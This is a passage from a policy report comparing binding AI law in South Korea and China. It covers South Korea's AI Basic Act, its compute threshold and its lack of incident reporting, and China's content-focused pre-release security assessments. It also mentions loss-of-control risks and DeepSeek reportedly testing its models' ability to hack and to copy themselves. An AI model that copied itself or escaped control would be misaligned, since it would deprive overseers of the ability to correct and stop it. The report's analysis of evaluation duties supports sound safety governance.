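Outside the EU, China and the American states, South Korea has the most developed binding law on general-purpose AI. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act and its enforcement decree require companies to assess and manage risks, and Article 30 adds the evaluation duty.

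The decree also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a model must also meet conditions on whether it is state of the art and how severe its risks are. The imaginary 405-billion-parameter model from earlier, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be a systemic-risk model in the EU but fall outside South Korea's top class. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might also fall outside that class if it was no longer state of the art.

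The act is less specific about extreme risks than its threshold suggests. Schwab and colleagues found references in it to critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but none to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A developer could therefore assess its model carefully and comply with the law without asking whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

The act also does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under separate guidelines, financial firms should report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. Including incidents that may occur covers some near misses, which most laws do not. But the guidelines are voluntary, cover only financial companies and set no penalty. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a rule for operators of the most powerful models, and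 this rule might close part of the gap.

South Korea has enforced its AI Basic Act gently. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, describes a first year focused on guidance rather than punishment, an approach that Amazon's cloud business has held up as an example for other countries. As a company the law regulates, Amazon may like the leniency, but some patience is fair when the duties are unclear. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports criticism that companies still don't know who has which duties, or who would be responsible if an AI system acted on its own and caused an accident.

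Amendments that took effect on 21 July dealt with other matters, including public purchasing of AI and help for vulnerable groups, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). South Korea has therefore reached the second degree of response, a binding duty, on risk assessment and evaluation, but there is little sign yet that officials check the results.

### China

China, unlike the EU or any American state, requires official review before release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must first register its model and pass a security assessment.

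The assessment is mainly about content. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable. A technical standard from April 2025 adds detail on 31 categories of risk, including content safety, discrimination and unfair commercial practices. A chatbot that refuses political questions could pass even if it can help with a cyberattack.

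Chinese documents do discuss extreme risks, but with less legal force:

| Instrument | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Registration and assessment of public services, mainly for content | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Monitoring and assessing AI risks, in general terms | Binding |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | AI security incidents, listed beside earthquakes and epidemics | Government planning |
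| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Guidance |
| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Four levels of incident, with steps for preparing and responding | Guidance |
| Industry safety commitments (2024, updated 2025) | Testing before release and throughout a model's life | Voluntary |

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the first version of the industry commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it has not published the results. The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have written a model safety framework. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release, but no company has to use it.

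Casper and colleagues' "yes" for model registration in China is therefore correct, but easy to misread. Their goal was for frontier models to be registered whether or not a company releases them. China's rule covers services offered to the public, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own research may not have to register it.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make safety frameworks compulsory. They argue that this would fit China's emergency system, in which prevention and monitoring come before response and recovery.

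China could adopt this more easily than most countries, because its regulators already assess public models before release and could add tests for hacking or biological weapons capabilities. Finding people to run those tests would be difficult, since checking a chatbot's answers about politics doesn't prepare someone well to judge its knowledge of virology. Regulators would also need to extend the review to models that companies use only in-house.
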